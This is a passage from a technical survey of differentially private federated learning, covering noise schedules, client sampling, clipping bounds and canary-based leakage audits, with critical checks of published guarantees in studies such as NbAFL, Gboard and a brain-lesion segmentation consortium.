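The d/(Nm) term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain without any privacy. The rest is the error added by record-level privacy against a server that sees every upload. It has two factors of d, one from the number of parameters that receive noise and one from the square of the clipping bound, which grows in proportion to d because longer gradients need a larger bound.

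The error from privacy noise exceeds the sampling error when a client's number of records, m, is below d/μ_G², where d is the number of model parameters. The client's records are then only as informative as about m²μ_G²/d records without the noise. At μ_G = 0.5, the noise adds very little error for a hospital with 1,200 records that helps fit a model with 20 coefficients. For a model with 7,850 parameters, the size of a simple linear classifier for MNIST, the same 1,200 records are as informative as about 46 without the noise.

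If only the broadcast needs protection, the privacy term falls by a factor of N to d²/(N²m²μ_G²). This agrees with the corrected noise term for NbAFL, which contains d/(m²N²) and gains a second factor of d if C² grows with d. The published NbAFL term differs because it has no d and falls only as 1/N.

The proof of the lower bound assumes that each client uses fresh records in every round, but the algorithms reuse theirs. Splitting the records among the rounds would satisfy this assumption but multiply the algorithms' error by the number of rounds. The claim that the algorithms are nearly optimal is therefore well supported but not fully proved. *Federated Estimation of Loading Spaces in Tensor Factor Models under Differential Privacy* avoids this problem by considering methods without repeated exchanges between clients and server. Its upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors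 when the patterns in the data are strong.

The upper bounds in *Statistical Limits* also imply that clients of different sizes should be weighted differently than in FedAvg. The best weight for a client is inversely proportional to the error of its contribution. When privacy noise dominates, this error falls as the square of the client's number of records. Hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records should therefore have weights of about 2%, 20% and 78%, rather than FedAvg's 10%, 30% and 60%. This assumes that all three draw patients from the same population. If they don't, the model will mostly fit the largest hospital.

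Convergence also depends on how much clients train between rounds. When each client trains to completion and the server averages the results once, a bias of order d²/m² remains, where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of records per client. Adding clients doesn't reduce this bias, because every client makes a similar error from having too little data. For a fixed number of parameters, the bias dominates the sampling error once there are more clients than records per client. One more private step on each client, using the curvature of that client's loss, removes most of the bias as long as there are far fewer than m² clients.

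If clients instead send a private gradient in every round, the bound has the same two parts as the exact solution. The initial error falls geometrically, and the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The number of rounds needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. In simulated logistic regressions, short runs at μ_G = 2 were about as accurate as runs without noise, but the error rose sharply beyond about 100 iterations.

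## Choosing the rounds, the participants and the noise schedule

A privacy guarantee caps the total privacy loss, but the server can still choose how many rounds to run, how many clients to include in each, how to distribute the noise across rounds and what clipping bound to use. Long runs do badly mainly because most schemes keep the noise constant. Including more clients in each round helps more than NbAFL's theory suggests. Adding more noise in early rounds helps if later training removes its effect, and a badly chosen clipping bound can reduce accuracy more than the noise does.

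### When to stop

In the quadratic example, each round multiplies the model's error by r. Let the squared error start at 1, and let σ be the noise per parameter that a single round would need. After T rounds, one more round removes r^{2T}(1 − r²) of the squared error. It also requires more noise in every round, which raises the accumulated noise by about dσ²/(1 − r²). The gain and the cost are equal at

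T ≈ ln[(1 − r²)²/(dσ²)] / ln(1/r²).

At r = 0.8 and σ = 0.001, this comes within one round of the exact values given earlier. The best T grows slowly as privacy weakens. Doubling the permitted μ divides σ² by four and adds about three rounds.

Nobody knows r for a neural network. T can instead be chosen by training with several values and keeping the best, but each run uses the private data again and adds to the privacy loss.

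Wei, Li and colleagues (2020), in *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a follow-up to NbAFL, shorten the run while it is under way. (Despite the title, the guarantee covers single records.) The clients add all the noise, because here the server is the adversary. After each round, clients test the new model and report the results. If the test loss has fallen by less than 0.001, the server cuts the remaining rounds by a factor β:

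new T = ⌊β(T − t)⌋ + t,

where t is the current round and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The clients then recalculate their noise. With Gaussian noise, μ² is the sum of Δ²/σ_t² over the rounds, where σ_t is the noise in round t, so a round with half the variance uses twice as much of the budget. If a run planned for 200 rounds stalls after 50 and β = 0.9, the new T is 185. The remaining three quarters of the budget now covers 135 rounds instead of 150, so the variance can fall by 10%. Each further stall multiplies the variance by 0.9, apart from rounding.

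In tests on MNIST with 50 clients, discounting performed nearly as well as the best fixed T found by search, and better at large ε. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a more adaptive use of the budget. The main reason is probably the falling noise level, which can outperform constant noise at any T. Results still depend on β and the initial T. Of the values they tried, β = 0.8 worked best, and results were better when the initial T was near the best value.

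The test results create a privacy problem because clients send them without noise to the server that the clients are supposed to be protected from. If the test records are separate from the training records, the training records keep their guarantee, since the tests use only the noised model. The test records have no protection. The problem does not arise if the server tests the model on its own data.

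### How many clients per round

In the NbAFL paper, Wei and colleagues also bound the loss when the server picks K of the N clients at random in each round (Theorem 3). They conclude that the best K lies between 0 and N, because adding clients brings in more data but weakens the achievable privacy.

The theorem doesn't establish this. At K = N the server picks everyone, so the bound should match the one for full participation, but its coefficient for the squared noise is 3ρ, six times the ρ/2 in the earlier theorem. For small K the coefficient is close to ρ, so part of the penalty for a large K comes from the proof technique.

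The theorem also relies on the faulty noise rule for sampled clients, which favors small groups. With 50 clients, 25 rounds and ε = 10, it allows 42% less noise on the broadcast for K = 20 than for K = 50. The corrected rule requires 25% more noise for K = 20. At ε = 50, the published rule adds server noise only when K is above 43. This cut-off alone could explain why the simulations show a best K below 50.

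Larger groups generally reduce the noise, by an amount that depends on where the extra clients come from. Suppose everyone knows who took part in each round, each client's update has length at most S, and each client takes part R times. The noise on the average update must then be

S√R/(Kμ).

If the server doubles K by recruiting new clients, R stays the same and the noise halves. If it selects the same clients twice as often, R doubles and the noise falls by only 29%.

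When the choice of clients is random and secret, the saving can disappear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, derive a convergence bound whose privacy-noise term doesn't depend on K. A larger group hides each client better in the sum but also includes each client more often, and the two effects cancel. The error from training on a random subset of clients still falls as 1/K.

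Their privacy theorem applies only if ε is at most a constant times q²T, where q = K/N. With the 763,430 Reddit users from the DP-FedAvg experiments and 5,000 rounds, q²T is about 0.2 for 5,000 clients per round and 0.00009 for 100. With groups as small as 100, the server can't use sampling to justify adding proportionally less noise to the sum. If the server has to keep the noise multiplier near 1 whatever the group size, the noise on the average falls as 1/K, as it did in those experiments.

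### Adding more noise early

Noise from an early round has mostly faded by the end of training. In the quadratic example, noise with variance v_t in round t adds d·r^{2(T−t)}·v_t to the final squared error. The privacy budget limits the sum of 1/v_t. Within that limit, the error is smallest when v_t is proportional to r^{−(T−t)}, so the noise is largest at the start.

With r = 0.8 and 17 rounds, constant noise has 17 times the variance in every round that a single round of training would need. The best schedule starts at 174 times that single-round variance and falls to 4.9 times, which halves the noise's contribution to the final error. The table uses the same settings as before, σ = 0.001 and an initial squared error of 1.

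| Parameters, d | Constant noise: best T and error | Best schedule: best T and error | Best schedule, unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 rounds, 0.0052 | 27 rounds, 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 11 rounds, 0.038 | 17 rounds, 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 6 rounds, 0.22 | 7 rounds, 0.20 | 0.25 |

As T increases, the error grows without limit if the noise is constant, but levels off under the best schedule. Under that schedule, running too long adds almost nothing to the error unless the noise is heavy. The sharp optimum in T therefore comes largely from holding the noise constant.

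Liu and Simeone (2020), in *Privacy For Free*, reach the same rule for wireless training, where devices send their gradients as analogue signals and the receiver's noise provides privacy. Their bound on the final loss multiplies the noise variance from round t by (1 − l/ρ)^{T−t}, with l and ρ as in NbAFL's convergence theorem, so noise in later rounds raises the bound more. If the channel and gradient bound stay constant and power is not limited, the best plan is to transmit weakly at first and more strongly later. The devices never need to add noise themselves, because lowering the transmission power has the same effect.

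*Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (2021) proves a better error bound for a schedule of this shape than for uniform noise. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025), each client saves part of its budget for later rounds, on the grounds that early training learns coarse features that tolerate more noise. *LAPA-based Dynamic Privacy Optimization for Wireless Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) instead sets each round's budget based on changes in the global gradient.

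### When a schedule is worth the trouble

The saving depends on how much of the early noise training erases. In the quadratic example, the best schedule's noise error is the following fraction of the error from constant noise:

(1 + r)(1 − r^T) / [T(1 − r)(1 + r^T)].

This is 0.51 for r = 0.8 and 17 rounds. For r = 0.999 and 100 rounds it is 0.999, because such slow training removes almost no noise.

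Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, give the general rule for models in which noise spreads linearly. Each round t should receive a share of the privacy budget proportional to √a_t, where a_t measures how strongly noise in that round affects the final result. Whether this favors early or late rounds depends on the step size and on how later training shrinks or amplifies the noise, both of which affect a_t.

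For nonlinear models, they optimise the whole schedule numerically by simulating training on public data. They measure error as the squared distance between the private model and one trained without noise. In centralised tests with a constant step size, the optimised schedule produced 1.0% to 1.8% less error than uniform noise for a logistic regression. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the difference was below 0.02%.

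The gain rose to 27% when the step size increased partway through training. A rule that made each round's budget proportional to its step size did equally well. At the strictest privacy level, test accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.4%. In another task, which trained only the last part of a network, the optimised schedule reduced the error by 4% to 8%. In the two runs that Biccari and Song examine closely, the schedule used more of the budget early, the opposite of the quadratic example. Adding less noise in late rounds may therefore not always be best.

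Yuan, Ni and colleagues report better results with noise that grows in *Amplitude-Varying Perturbation for Balancing Privacy and Utility in Federated Learning* (2023). They multiply the variance by a constant factor ϑ after every round and choose the starting level to meet the privacy guarantee. Over 17 rounds of the quadratic example, ϑ = 0.95 would reduce the noise error by 25% and ϑ = 1.05 would increase it by 40%. In their MNIST test with 10 of 100 clients per round, the lowest loss reached was 0.889 at ϑ = 1.05, 0.927 at ϑ = 0.95 and 0.941 with constant noise.

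This is weak evidence for growing noise. The figures come from single runs, and the listed starting noise levels don't match the formula given for them. By that formula, growing noise at ϑ = 1.05 over 17 rounds should start 17% below the constant level, but the listed value is 2.5% above it. If the listed values are accurate, the growing-noise run had more noise than the constant-noise run in every round and still reached a lower loss, so something other than the schedule must explain the difference.

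The convergence bound of Yuan and colleagues is also missing a factor of ϑ − 1 in a denominator, so its noise term vanishes when the noise is constant. With that factor restored, the noise term is smallest at ϑ = √A, where A is the factor by which one round shrinks the remaining loss. Since A is below 1, the corrected bound favors noise that decreases over the rounds.

Varying the noise between rounds doesn't help if each phone takes part only once and everyone knows in which round. A phone that joined in a round with less noise would have a weaker privacy guarantee than the others, so every round needs the full noise for a single release. Varying the noise makes sense when phones return often enough to balance rounds with less noise against rounds with more.

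### Where to clip

Lowering the clipping bound reduces the noise, but a bound that is too low distorts the average. Suppose two clients have one-parameter updates of 3 and −1, which average 1. Clipping with a bound of 1 changes them to 1 and −1, which average 0, so training stops even though changing the parameter would still benefit the clients overall. If both updates were 3, the same bound would only shorten the step from 3 to 1.

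Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence bound that contains this bias. It depends on how much the scaling factor min(1, C/length) varies between clients, and between random batches at the same client. Training on all local data in every step removes the variation between batches but not the variation between clients, which can be large if their data differ.

Clipping parameters instead of updates also prevents the average from leaving the ball of radius C, even if the best shared value lies outside it. In an example based on theirs, three clients have best values of −C/2, −C/2 and 7C, so the best shared value is 2C. If each client moves halfway to its own best value in every round and then clips its parameter, the average settles at C/4.

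Clipping can also help when clients train for many steps between rounds. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients. The best shared value is 0, but the clients' individual best values are 4, 1/2 and −1/6. If each client trains to completion, plain averaging settles at 1.44. Clipping each update to length 1 limits the influence of the client at 4 and moves the result to 0.67.

To measure how clipping affects accuracy, they set the bound at half the average update length and first trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 7.3 when they did not. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.5 and 1.6 points, respectively. ResNet-18's updates varied less in length between clients, which fits the theory.

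They then added client-level noise for ε = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In each round, 80 of the 1,920 clients took part, and all clients held similar data.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 616,000 | 51.9% | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 66.0% | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 76.4% | 0.5 | 5.2 |

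For the two smaller models, clipping reduced accuracy far more than the noise did, so a higher clipping bound might have helped. ResNet-18 lost much more accuracy to noise than to clipping, which suggests trying a lower bound. The conditions favored clipping because the clients were more alike than real clients would be. The 1,920 clients held 500 images each from a training set of only 50,000, so the average image must have been on about 19 clients.

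### Adjusting the clipping bound during training

Update lengths vary between models and change as training proceeds, so a fixed bound takes trial and error. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) sets the bound at a chosen quantile of the update lengths, such as the median. Each client sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its update is no longer than C. The server estimates the fraction b of such clients and updates

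C ← C · exp(−η_C(b − γ)),

where γ is the target fraction and η_C controls the speed. With γ = 0.5 and η_C = 0.2, the bound falls by about 10% per round if no update reaches it. A starting value ten times too high therefore takes about 23 rounds to correct.

The bits depend on private data, so the server has to add noise to their sum. This uses little of the privacy budget, because a single number needs far less precision than a model. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) uses noise with a standard deviation of one twentieth of the number of clients, which gives an error of about 5 percentage points in b. With 1,000 clients and a total noise multiplier of 5, keeping the overall guarantee unchanged requires only about 0.1% more noise on the model updates.

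Adaptive clipping can still fail. In Google's tests, a German next-word prediction model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Starting from a small clipping bound avoided the large initial noise that causes such failures. Another remedy was to let the estimated bound settle in a trial run and then train with a fixed bound, which was 5 in one case. The trial's privacy loss also counts unless the trial uses only public data.

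Newer methods fit the bound to each round or layer. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the server uses the median length of one round's updates as the bound for the next. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026), each client computes a separate bound for every layer from the median of its per-record gradient lengths. A median of clean gradients or updates depends on private data, and noise scaled to it can reveal it, so a full privacy guarantee has to account for the median too. Updates that already carry noise can be measured without this extra accounting, but in a large model their length may consist mostly of noise.

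*PAC-DP* (2026) changes the clipping bound on a fixed schedule. It sets each client's starting bound from that client's ε, using a relationship learned beforehand, keeps it constant for the first 60% of rounds and then gradually lowers it to about a tenth of its starting value. The noise shrinks in proportion, so its variance falls about a hundredfold while the privacy loss per round stays the same. Reducing the noise alone would use more of the privacy budget in later rounds. The smaller clipping bound limits how far late updates can move the model, but this does little harm if those updates are already small. *Dyn-D²P* (2025) also varies the clipping bound and the noise together, for networks of clients that train without a central server, and proves a bound on the resulting error.

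## Measured accuracy and measured leakage

In experiments, the same privacy guarantee reduces accuracy far less when each average includes thousands of clients than when it includes a handful. Known attacks recover much less information than the guarantees allow, especially if the attacker sees only the final model. The evidence is weakest for small groups, because several studies with few clients report good accuracy alongside a guarantee that their noise probably did not provide.

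### NbAFL on handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues tested NbAFL on MNIST with 50 clients, 25 rounds and δ = 0.01, at ε = 50, 60 and 100. Accuracy rose with ε, but they plot the results without listing the values. At ε = 60 they also compared 50, 60, 80 and 100 clients and found that more clients helped. They attribute this to both the extra training data and the lower noise, but the test does not separate the two effects.

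An ε of 50 allows an output to be e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely with a given record as without it. Someone who initially saw a one-in-a-billion chance that a patient's record was in the data could become practically certain that it was. If the published sensitivity were right, the noise in these runs would protect records better than this worst case, but an attacker starting from even odds could still guess correctly whether a record was included up to 95% of the time at ε = 50 and 99.9% at ε = 100.

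But the safe sensitivity requires 1,200 times as much noise as these runs had. The simulations therefore measure only the effect of very light noise, and they cannot be used to estimate how much the stated guarantee would harm convergence.

### Random canaries in a single training run

Andrew and colleagues measured accuracy and leakage together, on a much larger federation. Their 4.1-million-parameter model predicts the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Training took 2,048 rounds with 167 clients per round, and each of the 341,000 clients took part exactly once.

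Earlier audits required training a model thousands of times with and without a target. Andrew and colleagues needed only one training run because they added 1,000 fake clients, called canaries. Each canary draws a random direction and, when its turn comes, uploads a vector in that direction with the maximum length clipping allows. The attacker tries to tell from the model whether a given canary took part.

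The method relies on the fact that random directions in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the final model and a canary that never took part in training averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.0005 here. If the model retains a trace of the canaries that did take part, their cosines average more than zero. Andrew and colleagues fit a normal distribution to those 1,000 cosines, compare it with the distribution for absent canaries, and calculate the ε at which the two distributions would be this easy to tell apart.

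An attacker who sees every round computes each canary's cosine with every round's change to the model and keeps the largest value. A second set of 1,000 canaries, which never take part in training, shows how large that maximum gets by chance.

The canaries themselves reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The noise reduced it much more:

| Noise multiplier | Analytical ε | Next words predicted correctly |
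|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | 25.3% |
| 0.064 | 194 | 24.0% |
| 0.102 | 93.8 | 23.1% |
| 0.184 | 40.2 | 21.5% |
| 0.234 | 28.9 | 20.6% |

At the highest noise level, the model lost almost a fifth of its correct predictions, and the resulting ε of 29 is still a weak guarantee. This tradeoff was poor because each round had only 167 clients, which made the noise vector about 2.8 times as long as the clipping bound. In the Reddit experiment with DP-FedAvg, with 5,000 clients per round, the noise was only 0.23 times the clipping bound and accuracy hardly changed.

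An ε of about 5 would require a noise multiplier near 1. To keep the noise added to the average at the level in the table's last row, the server would need about 700 clients per round. If each client still took part only once, training would require a population of about 1.4 million.

### Seeing every round or only the last model

The leakage estimates come from runs at slightly different noise levels, with δ at about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

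| Noise multiplier | Analytical ε | Estimated ε, every round | Estimated ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

With light noise, an attacker who sees every round does about as well as the theory permits. The steep fall from 89 to 2.7 occurs because heavier noise makes a canary hard to distinguish from chance. The largest of 2,048 purely random cosines is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above zero. At a noise multiplier of 0.0986, a canary's cosine in the round it joins is about 10 standard deviations above zero, far higher than random fluctuation would produce. At 0.2317, it is typically only about 1/0.2317 ≈ 4.3 above, so the canary barely stands out.

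The analytical ε assumes that the attacker knows which round the target joined. Such an attacker can ignore the other 2,047 rounds and, at the highest noise level, guess correctly about 98% of the time. The estimate of 2.7 is therefore relevant to someone watching a network of anonymous phones, while the analytical ε of 30 is the appropriate figure for a hospital that knows when its partners took part.

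The estimates for the final model also follow from simple arithmetic. Each canary contributes once, but the final model contains noise from all 2,048 rounds, which is √2,048 ≈ 45 times as large as the noise from one. Dividing the signal by 45 and applying the exact conversion gives ε values of about 2.0, 0.95 and 0.38 for the three noise levels, close to the measured 1.97, 1.18 and 0.57. (This ignores the real clients' updates.)

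Much of this protection depends on using independent noise, because correlated noise leaves less noise in the final model. With the square-root method, the last broadcast has only about 3.5 times the noise that a single release would need for the same guarantee. Keeping the earlier models secret would therefore divide the signal by about 3.5, instead of by 45 as with independent noise.

### Why these are estimates

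A low estimate does not guarantee privacy, as Andrew and colleagues acknowledge. In the first row of the table, there is no noise and therefore no finite ε, yet the estimate for the final model is 4.60 because the other clients' updates partly hide each canary. An attacker who knew those updates could subtract them.

The estimates can also be too high. At the lightest noise, the estimate of 382 exceeds the analytical ε of 300, which is a proven upper limit. With δ below one in a million, ε depends on extremely rare outcomes, and 1,000 canaries are too few to measure how often those occur. The method extrapolates from the fitted normal distribution, so a small error in the fit can change a large ε considerably.

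A more cautious calculation counts the attacker's mistakes and allows for chance. At the highest noise level, it gives a lower bound of 0.41 on ε, with 95% confidence, for an attacker who sees every round. The true worst-case ε therefore lies between 0.41 and 30. With 1,000 canaries, this calculation cannot give a lower bound above 6.24, however bad the leak.

For a single Gaussian release, the method's estimate provably converges to the correct ε as the number of parameters grows. In simulations with a million parameters and a true ε of 3, the estimate averaged 2.96. No comparable proof covers a whole training run. A canary also tests only whether its own upload left a trace, whereas a real client's data may influence later rounds indirectly.

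### Two further canary tests

Andrew and colleagues repeated the experiment on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,383 writers as clients. At a noise multiplier of 0.16, the estimated ε was 17.9 with every round visible and 1.20 with only the final model visible. At 0.315, the values were 1.50 and 0.74.

The analytical values listed beside them, 33.8 and 12.0, look too low. Training passed over the clients five times, and five known appearances at a noise multiplier of 0.16 correspond to an ε of roughly 150. The gap between the two attackers does not depend on those values. In separate runs, Andrew and colleagues inserted each canary one, two, four or eight times, and the estimates rose sharply with every doubling. This supports limiting how often a client takes part.

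*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) gives the attacker less freedom by requiring the rogue client to design a training example, such as an image, instead of uploading an arbitrary vector. The client simulates other clients on public data to find an example whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to their updates. The test runs many trial rounds, includes the example in about half of them, and calculates a per-round ε from how often the attacker wrongly guesses whether it was included. An accounting formula then combines these values over the whole run.

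The measured ε per round was one-fifth to one-quarter of the theoretical limit. For a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the measured total ε was about 6, while the formal guarantee was 50.

Part of that gap probably comes from the measurement method. Andrew and colleagues ran both tests on a small network for clothing images with an analytical ε of 34.5. CANIFE estimated ε at 0.88, but the lower bound from random canaries was 1.82, so CANIFE underestimated the leakage by at least half. Andrew and colleagues' own estimate was 6.8, which is possible but unconfirmed.

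### Central and local noise with four participants

Canaries measure the trace of a whole client. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) instead tested noise against Nasr and colleagues' 2018 attack on single records, in its original setting of four participants. Participants added the local noise to their gradients, for a record-level ε of 8.6. The central noise had a participant-level ε of 5.8. Both used δ = 10⁻⁵.

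In the table, each pair of attack scores is for a passive and an active participant, and guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Noise | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | none | 82% | 73%, 75% |
| | local | 68% | 52%, 55% |
| | central | 69% | 58%, 52% |
| Shopping records | none | 84% | 65%, 68% |
| | local | 65% | 58%, 54% |
| | central | 70% | 53%, 55% |
| Texas hospital stays | none | 56% | 62%, 66% |
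| | local | 48% | 56%, 58% |
| | central | 45% | 54%, 52% |

Noise removed most of the attackers' advantage and lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points. Neither kind of noise was clearly better. In several rows the active attacker did worse than the passive one, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The two values of ε are not comparable either, because their privacy guarantees cover different units.

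Light noise had much less effect. With a clipping bound of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.006 per parameter, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 76%, but the passive attacker still scored 70%. In the canary results, light noise seemed enough to protect the final model, but here the attacker is a participant who receives the model repeatedly.

The participant-level guarantee is hard to believe. Hiding one of four participants at ε = 5.8 in a single round requires noise of about a fifth of the clipping bound on every parameter. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector would be about 200 times as long as the longest permitted update, and more rounds would require more noise. McMahan and colleagues found that a ratio of about 12 was enough to ruin their language model. An image classifier that still reaches 69% almost certainly had less noise than the guarantee requires. The 82% baseline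 is also puzzling, because Nasr and colleagues reported 44% on new images for a centrally trained AlexNet. The drop in attack accuracy is therefore better evidence than either the ε or the absolute accuracies.

Hiding single records does not hide what a participant's records have in common. In another test, Naseri and colleagues trained a model to classify faces by gender while an attacker tried to infer the race of people in another participant's photographs. Local noise at ε = 10.7 did not significantly affect the attack. With ten participants and central noise at ε = 8.1, the model was 83% accurate, but the attack's success fell only from 87% to 85%. At ε = 4.7, the model's accuracy was 57%, little better than random guessing.

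Naseri and colleagues also trained a word predictor on posts by 51,548 Reddit users. Its accuracy fell from about 20% to 16% at ε = 1.2. They describe the loss as very small and link this to the large number of participants, but it is a fifth of the correct predictions, a larger share than in their test with 2,400 writers of handwritten digits. Only about ten users took part in each round, which removed most of the advantage of a large population.

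### Google's keyboard models

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. Its language models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible readings of what someone types. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports on more than twenty of these models, which have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. All were trained with correlated noise and have client-level privacy guarantees.

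Google estimates that the populations ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices, depending on language and country. The recommended setting was at least 6,500 devices per round with a noise multiplier of 7. The total privacy loss was between 0.2 and 2 in zero-concentrated DP. This corresponds to μ between 0.63 and 2, so an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly at most 62% of the time for the best-protected model and 84% for the least protected.

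Google trained models with 500 devices per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, then with 6,500 devices and a multiplier of 7. Both the group and the noise on the sum grew thirteenfold, so the noise on the average stayed the same. Final accuracy on more than three language tasks was similar or slightly better with the larger groups. For the same pattern of participation, the second setup reduces μ thirteenfold.

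Population size sets the limit, because larger groups use up the available phones sooner. With a million devices and 6,500 per round, a phone can wait at most about 153 rounds before taking part again, so it may take part 20 times over 3,000 rounds. With 16.6 million devices, no phone needs to take part more than twice. If the noise were independent, the smaller population would need about three times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

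In practice, phones often rejoin training sooner than they have to. Phones training a Spanish model could have gone 647 rounds between appearances, but with a 24-hour waiting period the gap was only 313. Pretraining on public web text also helped by cutting about 1,000 rounds from the training needed to reach a given accuracy.

The trusted-hardware system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 improved the schedule further, and its English model also trained in three weeks instead of two months. The live test compared that model only with another private one, so it does not measure how much adding noise reduces accuracy. The closest public measurement for this kind of population is the Reddit experiment with DP-FedAvg.

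### Brain scans from 33 institutions

A group of hospitals cannot have thousands of members. In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 33 million parameters to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The data came from 1,251 patients at 33 institutions, with 4 to 171 patients at each. Six institutions took part in each of 20 rounds, and the server added noise intended to hide any one institution's entire contribution.

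The Dice score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. The three tumour regions have different names in the text and the results table, so they are numbered here.

| Noise | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.669 | 0.685 | 0.790 |
| ε = 10 per round | 0.676 | 0.687 | 0.796 |
| ε = 1 per round | 0.636 | 0.531 | 0.527 |

At ε = 10 per round, the scores were slightly better than without noise. At ε = 1 they fell by 3, 15 and 26 points, a wider range than the "roughly 10–15" in the paper's discussion.

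Khan and colleagues add up the ε of each round to get a total of 200 or 20. If the noise in each round is right, these totals overstate the privacy loss, because each institution took part in only about four rounds. Exact accounting for four rounds gives totals of about 26 and 1.6. An ε of 1.6 for a whole hospital, with six hospitals per round and a usable model, would be remarkable.

However, the noise added in each round is very unlikely to have been the right size. The server clips each layer's parameters to length 100 and estimates the sensitivity by replacing one institution's contribution with an artificial one. If that institution has the average weight of one sixth, the replacement typically moves the result by at least about 17. The paper's formula then gives a standard deviation of about 8 for the noise on every parameter at ε = 10. But after clipping, a typical parameter is at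 most 0.17 in a layer with 350,000 parameters, the average for this network. Noise almost 50 times that size would have destroyed the model, yet its scores matched those without noise.

One possible explanation is that the paper gives the total of 200 only "for the monitored weight tensor", which is a single block of parameters. If the other blocks received less noise or none, the total does not apply to the whole broadcast model.

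The sensitivity estimate has a separate flaw: it covers only the updates that arrive. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a safe limit of 4C, where C is the clipping bound. A limit of 2C also follows, because any weighted average of clipped vectors has length at most C. Using either limit would have increased the noise further.

### Phones and hospitals compared

The studies' privacy guarantees protect different things, so their ε values cannot be ranked directly. The last column gives a judgement based on the calculations above and in earlier sections.

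| Task | Protected unit | Clients, total and per round | Stated guarantee | Result without noise and with it | Did the noise provide the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard language models | device | 0.8–16.6 million; 6,500 | μ of 0.63 to 2 | no direct comparison | yes |
| Reddit word prediction, DP-FedAvg | user | 763,430; 5,000 | ε = 4.6 | 17.6%, 17.5% | if the choice of clients stays secret |
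| Stack Overflow word prediction | user | 341,000; 167 | ε = 28.9 | 25.3%, 20.6% | yes |
| MNIST, NbAFL | record | 50; 50 | ε = 50 to 100 | graphs only | no |
| Brain tumours | institution | 33; 6 | ε = 20 in total | mean Dice 0.71, 0.56 | very doubtful |
| Shopping records, central noise | participant | 4; 4 | ε = 5.8 | 84%, 70% | very doubtful |

The credible guarantees all come from large populations, and the formula for independent noise on an average update shows why. Over all d parameters of a model, the noise vector has length

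S√(Rd)/(Kμ),

where K is the number of clients per round, R the number of rounds each one joins and S the clipping bound. Take a keyboard model with 4.4 million parameters and μ = 1. With 6,500 phones per round that each take part twice, the noise is about 0.46S long, less than half the longest possible update. With twelve hospitals that take part in all of 20 rounds, it is about 780S. To bring the noise down to S, the hospitals would have to train a model with seven parameters.

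Hospitals can do much better by protecting patients instead of institutions. If each of the twelve holds 1,200 patients with one record each, and clips every record's gradient to length C_g, the average is over 14,400 records. For 20 single gradient steps at μ = 1, the noise is then only about 0.65C_g long. (This counts adding or removing a record; replacement would double it.)

Twenty steps are rarely enough to train a network, and 2,000 steps would raise the noise to 6.5C_g. A consortium can reduce the noise by starting from a model trained on public data and adjusting only a small part of it. With 10,000 trainable parameters, 2,000 steps need noise of about 0.31C_g, a lower ratio than for the phones. With this approach, the hospitals give up client-level protection and need enough public data to do most of the training beforehand.
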